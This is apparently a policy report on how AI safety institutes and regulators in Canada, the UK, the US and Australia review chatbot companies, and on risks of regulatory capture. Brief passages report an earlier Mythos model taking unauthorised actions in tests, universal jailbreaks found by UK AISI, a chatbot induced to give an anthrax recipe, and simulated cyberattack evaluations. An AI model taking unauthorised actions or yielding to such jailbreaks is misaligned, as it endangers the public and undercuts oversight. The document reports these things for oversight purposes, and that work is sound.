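The federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated ChatGPT from 2023 until 6 May 2026. They are the best comparison with the Canadian AI Safety Institute because they examined the same company and published their findings.

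The investigators examined much more than ChatGPT's public behaviour. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI gave them extensive written answers through its lawyers, and they interviewed relevant employees. They also received the results of OpenAI's internal evaluations of its privacy measures and ran their own tests of the models. OpenAI had no right to refuse, but much of the evidence still came from the company's own account, as it does in a voluntary review.

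More than 99 percent of the data OpenAI used in the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums. The investigators found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information this way, some of it about children or about people's health and political views. Three of the four offices found that OpenAI did not have valid consent. It had never checked how accurate ChatGPT's statements about individuals were, and it had released the models before finalising a policy on how long to keep personal data.

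The commissioners did not accept every complaint. They agreed that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose and that using conversations with users to improve the models was not inappropriate in itself. But they said OpenAI should have been clearer about this use, and three offices thought it should have asked for express consent.

OpenAI made some of the changes in response to a preliminary report from the commissioners, who then assessed them. It now uses a filter to find and mask personal details in training data, and has adopted formal rules for deleting data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* also lists promises with deadlines. Within three months, for example, OpenAI had to warn people using ChatGPT without an account that it might review their chats and train on them. Within six months, it had to make the data it gives users about themselves easier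 to understand. It must send the commissioners quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

These promises are much easier to check than those in OpenAI's letter to Solomon, which set no comparable dates, but the quarterly reports come from the company itself.

The investigation was slow, and its published outcomes include no fine. It covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began, but by May 2026 users were talking to newer ones. Under the main private-sector privacy law, the federal commissioner cannot fine a company or order it to change, and must ask a court to act. The provincial commissioners can issue orders, and Quebec's can also impose fines.

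The four offices reached different conclusions because their laws differ. The federal commissioner found the complaint well founded but "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI's existing and promised changes would deal with it. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because their laws on consent do not allow OpenAI's models to rely on scraped data. Quebec considered some issues resolved, but not consent. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (Dufresne, 2026), the federal commissioner also called for more modern privacy laws.

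### American and Australian demands for information

The FTC and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, have asked chatbot companies questions much closer to those a review of consumer safeguards would need to answer.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers who use them as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, enforce their own age limits, make money from user engagement and handle personal information. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written reports for a study without suspecting any company of breaking the law. If a company ignores such an order, the FTC can go to court, and the company may face daily penalties.

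The FTC cannot use section 6(b) to order changes. To do that, it would need to prove in a separate case that a company had deceived or unfairly harmed its users. It also has no deadline for publishing what it learns. It sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A chatbot company could replace its main model several times in that period.

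In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to four smaller companies with companion chatbots (Character Technologies, Glimpse.AI, Chai Research and Chub AI), requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. eSafety uses the notices to check companies against government expectations about online safety. The expectations are not directly enforceable, but a company that fails to answer a notice can face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. Australia also has enforceable industry codes, which began to apply to companion chatbots in March 2026.

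A company may not answer promptly even when the law requires it to. In February 2023 eSafety sent Twitter, now X, a legal notice asking how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The company left some answers blank, and eSafety fined it A$610,500 that October. X challenged the notice in court, arguing in part that it did not apply to the new company that had absorbed Twitter. X lost in October 2024 and lost its appeal in July 2025, almost two and a half years after eSafety sent the notice.

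| | Canadian privacy commissioners | US Federal Trade Commission | Australia's eSafety Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Compel testimony and records; some offices can issue orders | Compel written reports for a study | Compel answers about safety measures |
| Time | 2023 to May 2026 | Began September 2025; no deadline to publish | Began October 2025 |
| Information | Written answers, staff interviews, internal evaluations, own tests | Answers on testing, age limits, revenue and data use | Answers on protecting children from sexual content and self-harm |
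| Findings | OpenAI's early training broke privacy laws | A study cannot itself establish a breach | A notice cannot itself establish that a chatbot is safe |
| Changes | Data filter, deletion rules, commitments with dates | Orders cannot require any | Notices cannot require any, but codes can |
| Penalties | None in the published outcomes | Only for failing to answer | Up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer |

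A demand for information can still persuade a company to act before the regulator reaches a conclusion. On 29 October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, citing press reports and questions from regulators. Parents were also suing the company, so regulators were not the only source of pressure. Still, this was a bigger change for young users than any that OpenAI promised Canada.

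A regulator can also act quickly if the law lets it stop a service first and investigate later. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age question for new users. But millions of people lost access in the meantime, and the authority had acted before it knew whether its concerns were justified.

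### What Bill C-34 would require of chatbots

Canada introduced a bill on 10 June 2026 that proposed duties for chatbots. One reason given in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* is that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. Solomon had wanted to wait for the institute's review of OpenAI, but the institute had still published nothing when the government proposed the duties.

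A division of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) deals with chatbots that are open to the public, can simulate a lasting human-like relationship and have more than a certain number of users. The government would set that number later, and could also extend the rules to cover smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk. The bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which has received most of the public attention, would not apply to chatbots.

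A company running such a chatbot would have to take adequate measures against the seven kinds of harmful content on the list the McGill researchers used. It would also have to reduce the risk that the chatbot will pretend to be a human or a licensed professional, encourage suicide or violence, or manipulate users into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people.

If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously injure somebody, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment.

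The rules on calling the police are much weaker. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would have to publish guidelines on when companies *should* notify the RCMP about a risk of death or serious injury. Companies would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that they use to decide when to notify the RCMP. So a company could apparently comply with this part of the bill without having a referral threshold. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, pointed out that the bill requires companies to disclose their policies on such incidents but not to report the incidents themselves.

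A strict duty to report could flood the police with harmless cases, so there is good reason for caution. An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, objected that even the current text could expose private conversations to the police, because the RCMP might count as a crisis service. That seems to misread the crisis rule, which requires the chatbot to direct the *user* to the service but does not require the company to pass on the conversation. The worry is stronger for the safety plans, because a company that has to disclose how often it contacts the police may find a low number harder to defend than a high one.

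The Commission would have far broader powers than the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It could summon witnesses, take evidence under oath and demand documents. Its inspectors could require anyone to hand over records needed to check compliance, and could enter premises with a warrant. The Commission could also order a company to change its practices and have the Federal Court enforce the order.

Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A company with revenue of C$20 billion could face up to C$600 million for one violation. A company that ignored an order could face a criminal fine of up to 5 percent of revenue. A company could defend itself by showing that it had taken all reasonable care.

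With these powers, an investigator could question OpenAI's staff under oath about who decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But the Commission could use the powers only to check whether a company is complying with the Act, which would not require companies to report anyone. OpenAI might therefore argue that its files on individual referral decisions were irrelevant. The Commission could answer that it needed them to check whether the company's safety plan was accurate. The bill allows the government to remove this doubt by regulating how companies must respond when users express violent intentions. Enforcing a demand for records held in California could still take time.

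The bill would also let users flag a chatbot's failure to respond to a crisis, and the company would have to report how many such flags it received. Employees could write to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential. Approved researchers could get access to some company data. But companies would not have to search conversations for harmful content, so the monitoring that caught the shooter's first account would be largely up to them.

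### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Parliament had not passed Bill C-34 by early December. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting the week of 16 November. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reported that one day of public testimony remained as of 5 December and that the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in the form it wants.

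Even if the bill passes, many of its details would still have to be decided and its provisions brought into force. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told the committee that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. He supported a legal duty to act responsibly but objected to so much uncertainty. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effect would depend on the details (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). DLA Piper expected that bringing all the provisions into force would take years.

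Leaving the details until later lets the Commission adapt its rules as chatbots change. It also gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute some bargaining power in the meantime, because companies can no longer hope to avoid a law by cooperating but can still hope to influence those 50 decisions. For example, the government could give OpenAI a deadline to provide evidence from its files, and say that it will write the rules on police referrals with or without that evidence.

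## Does dependence on companies' cooperation weaken the reviewer?

A reviewer that needs a company's permission has reasons to be lenient with it. But there is no public evidence that a company has persuaded UK AISI, US CAISI or the Canadian AI Safety Institute to soften a finding. That is only partly reassuring, because the institutes do much of their work in private. The best-documented threats to an institute's independence have come from politicians in Washington.

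### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Companies want the state's power to coerce because it can bring them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices.

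Stigler's main example was truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, American states tended to set stricter limits where railway journeys were shorter, because trucks competed best over short distances. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A later essay in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

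The theory needs adapting for AI institutes, which can't grant licences or keep a competitor off the market but can offer a company a way to reassure the public. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", even though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss quote the letter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) but warn that it proves little, because it shows only what one interested observer expected.

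Capture can work through officials' material interests, such as a future job, a bigger budget or continued access to a company's models. It can also work through information, if reviewers know only what the company chose to show them. Officials may also come to share the company's outlook after months of working with its staff, and find it hard to imagine another approach. This requires no bribe or threat, and officials may not notice it happening.

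Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They ask anyone alleging it to show three things:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to challenge
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, neither a company's motive nor its benefit is enough to prove regulatory capture. They accept that a standard this strict may miss real cases. This is a particular problem for voluntary reviews, where the evidence of a company's actions might be a few confidential emails.

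They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak" capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. An institute could be too gentle with OpenAI and still find weaknesses that nobody else would have.

### Fear of losing access

UK AISI has valuable access that it could lose. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. AISI released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

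No public evidence suggests that Anthropic was retaliating against UK AISI for having recorded an earlier Mythos model taking unauthorised actions during tests. Anthropic had a safety reason to pause some outside tests after the accident, and the White House reportedly wanted American officials to test new models first.

An institute should worry more about losing access if several companies might withdraw together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it tests four models a year from one company, and that a harsh report has a 10 percent chance of ending this access for two years. The expected loss from publishing is 0.8 of a test, which is small compared with the benefit of revealing a serious weakness. But if there is a 50 percent chance that three such companies will all withdraw for two years, the expected loss is 12 tests. The White House's reported request to OpenAI and Anthropic showed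 that one event could threaten access to several companies at once.

UK AISI seems willing to publish findings that reflect badly on companies. It has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and it did not vouch for OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 when it couldn't check the repair. But it did not name the two systems in its comparison of biological safeguards, and outsiders can't tell whether this protected the public from attackers, the companies from embarrassment, or both.

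### Influence over scope and publication

Companies influence what the institutes examine. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and it negotiated with the Canadian AI Safety Institute over what the institute would receive. According to The Star, UK AISI's researchers do not get information about how companies train their leading models. Even if everyone is honest, a reviewer can report accurately on everything it saw and still miss the most important problem.

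It is much less clear whether companies influence what the institutes publish. UK AISI shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It often has good reason to, since its testers have, for example, persuaded a chatbot to give a recipe for anthrax. But the same secrecy would hide a company's request to remove an embarrassing paragraph. Most of the testing agreements are also confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a company has the right to make such a request or insist on it.

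### Staff who move between companies and institutes

Several of UK AISI's leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team. According to AISI, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a valuation of $900 billion, so he gave up a large potential gain. The sale removed the most obvious financial conflict of interest, but it could not remove any friendships or shared outlook.

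Future jobs may matter more than past ones. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Some describe their time there as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI might hesitate to embarrass it, or might try to impress it by finding a flaw its engineers missed. These incentives are reasons for caution, but there is no documented case of a UK AISI employee softening a finding for a past or future employer.

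Other parts of the British government face the same problem. When the chair of a government-backed innovation agency took a prominent role at Anthropic, the company said the chair would stay out of any matters involving Anthropic, according to MLex's *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. That is a sensible minimum, but it would be harder at an institute where most of the work involves a handful of companies.

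### Ministries that promote AI and examine it

All three institutes belong to departments that want their country's AI industry to grow. The conflict is clearest in Canada. The Canadian AI Safety Institute says part of its purpose is "paving the way for the responsible adoption of AI", and its minister, Evan Solomon, is also responsible for helping Canadian AI companies expand.

A June 2026 briefing note from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists both jobs. The government's new AI strategy gives the institute another $50 million and provides small and medium-sized businesses with $700 million worth of affordable computing power. It also includes a "trusted AI" certification programme. In August 2025 the government signed a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian language model developer, to explore using its products in public services.

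This conflict could make a review too harsh as well as too lenient. A minister who wants people to adopt AI may not welcome a frightening report about ChatGPT. But a minister who wants Canadian companies to succeed has less reason to protect OpenAI, which competes with Canada's Cohere. There is no public evidence that either motive affected the institute's review, and the institute has published no findings on OpenAI that outsiders could examine for bias.

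Britain's renaming of its institute in February 2025 tests the theory better, because the government also changed the institute's focus. The government said the new AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute would no longer monitor risks to society. On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

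This would not establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard. Someone could reasonably argue that the public needs an institute that studies bias, and the change of emphasis is on record. But announcing a partnership with Anthropic on the same day does not show that the company asked for the change. The government may have preferred security and growth for its own reasons. UK AISI also continued to study some social effects of chatbots, including emotional dependence, so its work changed less than the announcement suggested.

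### Pressure from politicians

US CAISI's recent history shows that a reviewer can lose independence to its own government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it, and replaced Burns within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cited an official who said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites* (Straight Arrow News) reported that the administration had pushed Burns out over ties to Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

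By November US CAISI still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026)). Critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer relationship with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

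Politicians also press for findings they want. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told US CAISI to check whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In August 2026 Ro Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, complained to the commerce secretary that the centre had stopped publishing these results. He also asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements and why, according to press reports, it had been blocked from publishing assessments. His questions are fair, but he and the administration both assumed that testers should look for faults in a rival country's products.

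Companies may become more guarded if they think officials will use a review against them. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, a source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed the company for not appreciating "ideological differences", according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House said it had first threatened the restrictions because an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of Anthropic, ruling it unconstitutional.

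Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that by September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes US CAISI, was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side". Even if the centre's testers ignored this, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether a good or bad result reflected a company's safeguards or its standing with the administration.

In Canada, Solomon had promised the public "accountability" before the institute had finished its work. A minister in that position may prefer getting a concession from a company to waiting for a finding, because the minister can announce a concession the day the company makes it and take credit for it, while a finding takes months and may show that earlier concessions achieved little.

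### The case for working closely with companies

Close cooperation with companies benefits the reviewer. Safeguard testers need to understand systems that few people outside the leading companies have built, so a rule against hiring from those companies would exclude many of the best candidates. Trust also encourages companies to share unreleased prototypes.

Cooperation also speeds up repairs. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's attacks on safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. "They actually strengthen their system with us," he said. After US CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them in one day, which would have been less likely if the two sides had communicated through lawyers.

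But these successes are weak evidence of independence, because the companies wanted to know about the flaws. A harder test would be a finding that a company's staff should have reported a user to police. No institute is known to have made such a finding about a chatbot company, so nobody knows how independent an institute would be in that situation.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an examiner comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, well below the cost of a proper audit at most plants. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had never taken.

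Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. In the other, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
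3. Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these back-checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Many of their false readings were just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The figures for particles in boiler smoke show the pattern clearly. Each is the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit:

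| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment and central payment, with back-checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system made false reports of compliance about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

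The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

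Auditors, however, reported about 0.10 standard deviations more pollution under the new system, because they were hiding less of it. A minister who saw only their reports would have concluded that the reform had failed. Similarly, if a more independent reviewer finds more failures in a chatbot's safeguards, the safeguards have not necessarily got worse.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

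The results are partly encouraging for AI institutes. Taxpayers fund them, so OpenAI can't reward a lenient reviewer with a higher fee. But a company can still refuse a voluntary reviewer, whereas plants under Gujarat's new system had to accept the auditor they were given. Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire private auditors. This arrangement is much closer to Gujarat's old system, because the companies choose the auditors.

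A government could instead pick each company's auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund. A public institute could then recheck one in five of the auditor's judgements, chosen at random. If the auditor had falsified ten judgements, the institute would have about an 89 percent chance of rechecking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

However, judging chatbots is harder than measuring smoke, and there are so few leading AI companies that the approved auditors might all have worked for most of them. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. Without similar powers, a government might get more honest reports without making chatbots any safer.

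### Remedies for dependence

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at its negotiations with companies, and the same right to take a company to court. A company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. In a chatbot review, a suicide prevention charity could join the institute's team and see the same evidence.

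Adding a charity to the review would help most against a shared outlook, because its staff would bring different assumptions. But it would also increase the risk of leaks, and some groups would want a particular finding. A voluntary agreement could give the charity information and a seat in the review, but the right to sue would require a law. Canada already has an outside advisory group that suggests research priorities for its institute, though that is a much smaller role than taking part in a review.

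Before testing starts, the company and the institute could agree on a publication date. The company might get 30 days to correct errors and point out details that would help an attacker, but it could not veto publication. This would protect the institute when it has bad news, because publishing on an agreed date would not look hostile. The agreement would have to bind ministers too, because the reported obstacle in the American case was the government, and an agreement with companies alone would not have helped.

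UK AISI receives £66 million a year and has long-term funding commitments, while US CAISI gets $10 million. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. An examiner shouldn't have to rely on the companies it examines to argue for its budget, even though the request may be sincere and the centre probably needs the money. A legislature could set the budget for several years, or charge every large developer a compulsory fee.

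The Ukrainian news article *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent standards body modelled on FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, charges its members fees and can discipline them. A similar AI body would be more independent of ministers, but it could easily become dependent on the industry unless a public regulator supervised it.

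An institute could require staff to sell shares in AI companies, bar them from reviewing recent employers and make them wait before joining a company they have tested. A long unpaid wait would make it even harder to recruit people who are already giving up large salaries. A six-month paid wait for senior staff and lead testers would be more practical. Job offers during a review should also count as a conflict of interest, since a tester might become more lenient long before changing employer.

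None of these measures gives the institute a right to enter the company, so it would still fear losing access. They would also be hard to evaluate. ProMarket has published a proposal to score agencies' decisions on an agreed index of capture, but acknowledged that there are no accepted measures of capture and too few unbiased people to apply them.

Institutes could start more simply, by logging every request from a company or minister to narrow a test, delay a report or change its wording. An outside auditor could read the full log, and the public could see how many requests each company and ministry made and how many the institute accepted. The log would provide some of the evidence of industry action that Carpenter and Moss require, which outsiders currently have almost no way to obtain.

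## What does the public learn from a voluntary review?

The public usually learns that a review is under way, plus whatever the company or a minister chooses to add. UK AISI's reports on named models are much more informative, but the recent ones mainly cover cyberattacks. In 2026 the US government paused its institute's public reports and refused to publish the rules of its new testing programme.

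### What a useful report contains

An outsider needs eight pieces of information to judge a review:

1. Scope: which harms and safeguards the reviewers examined, and which they left out.
2. Product version: the model, app and settings, with the dates of the tests.
3. Access: what the company provided and what it refused to provide.
4. Method: how the reviewers chose their tests or case files, and how they judged them.
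5. Findings: the results, with the number of tests and the margin of error.
6. Company response: what the company changed, and who checked the change.
7. Unresolved problems: the weaknesses that remain, in general terms.
8. Follow-up date: when somebody will test again.

Leaving out what reviewers had access to is especially misleading. A statement that reviewers found no mistakes in OpenAI's police referrals would mean little if they had never seen a referral file.

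The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on 8 July 2026, covers about half of this list. The institute wants evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact system and settings, and the limits of the results. It also wants them to disclose conflicts of interest, which would be a good ninth item. But it doesn't ask them to report what a company refused to show, what the company fixed or when they will test again. The guidance is about measuring AI systems, which can end with a score rather than the changes that a review of safeguards is supposed to lead to.

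The guidance explains uncertainty particularly well. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its score runs from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. Results from small tests are much less certain. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT's app offered support in six of 12 self-harm conversations, which gives an interval of about 25 to 75 percent.

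The institute recommends that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default and give more sensitive details only to developers and trusted bodies such as governments. It has not published even a basic account of its own work on OpenAI. The public has the same need to know what the reviewers saw even if, as the institute could argue, reading a company's protocols is not technically an evaluation.

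### Who controls the wording?

The table applies the list to UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's September 2025 summary of its work with both institutes, and Solomon's statements in April 2026:

| | UK AISI's report | OpenAI's summary | Solomon's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the wording | UK AISI | OpenAI | The minister |
| Scope | Cyber abilities and safeguards | Biological safeguards and the security of ChatGPT Agent | "Protocols" and "systems" |
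| Product version | GPT-5.5, but not a working copy of the final safeguards | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and prototypes | Not given |
| Access | Included OpenAI's list of malicious requests | Described in detail | Full access, then talks about what access would cover |
| Method | Expert attacks, with the time taken | Rounds of attack and repair | Not given |
| Findings | A universal jailbreak after six hours | Two security flaws and more than a dozen reports of weaknesses | None |
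| Company response | Several updates | Repairs described by type | None from the review |
| Unresolved problems | Could not confirm that the final safeguards worked | None listed | None listed |
| Follow-up date | None known | Work "ongoing", no date | A report promised, no date |

UK AISI publishes enough figures for readers to draw their own conclusions. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Readers can calculate from the three successes in 10 attempts that Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the simulated network used to test GPT-5.5 had no active defences, which is an important limit. These results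 measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards stop it.

According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, UK AISI had at one point published only two detailed evaluations but had tested 22 anonymous models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. A government can learn from these totals that the problem is widespread, but parents can't use them to choose a chatbot for a child because the models aren't named.

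OpenAI's summary has the most detail on access and repairs, but readers get UK AISI's opinion only in the company's paraphrase. OpenAI also reported more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing in three campaigns but gave no failure rate. It presented the work as good for innovation and AI adoption, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the successes.

A minister can inform the public much faster than an institute, and in plainer language. But Solomon's claim about full access was impossible to check, and his later remarks undermined it. Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that existing rules were so opaque that the minister had to meet with OpenAI's executives just to understand its safety policies.

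The reviewer should write the main report, and the company should be able to add a reply in its own words. Readers could then see where the two disagree.

### The secret American framework

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that the White House did not intend to publish the voluntary testing framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Officials went through the framework that day with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. US agencies had until 1 August to design it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the agencies had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it.

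The order classifies the method for testing cyber capabilities and the threshold at which a model falls under the framework, but it neither classifies the framework itself nor requires the government to publish it. The official said that the fact that things are unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is a defense of the government's right to keep the rules private, but not a reason to do so. The White House also argued that some national security tests have to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

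Journalists soon learned some of the framework's contents. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not define "state-of-the-art" clearly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reported that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Even the companies involved largely relied on memory of the text.

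Critics came from across the political spectrum. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) compared the testing programme to a black box. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported the practical objection that companies that officials had not briefed might stay out because they didn't know what they would be agreeing to.

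Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) in September. The letter came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages, but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure of the White House's AI framework. They warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture.

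The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government's letter of 30 October listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government justified withholding it by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protections for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Another 28 records identify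 "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it had drawn these names from companies' confidential customer lists.

In August, the official implied that at least some of the framework was unclassified. By October, the government was warning of "grave damage to national security" and said it could not safely release any part of the 60 pages. The framework may contain the classified threshold, or officials may have classified it later. But it is hard to believe that all of its seven pages are equally sensitive, including any that explain how a company signs up.

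The secrecy extended to test results. In June officials told US CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

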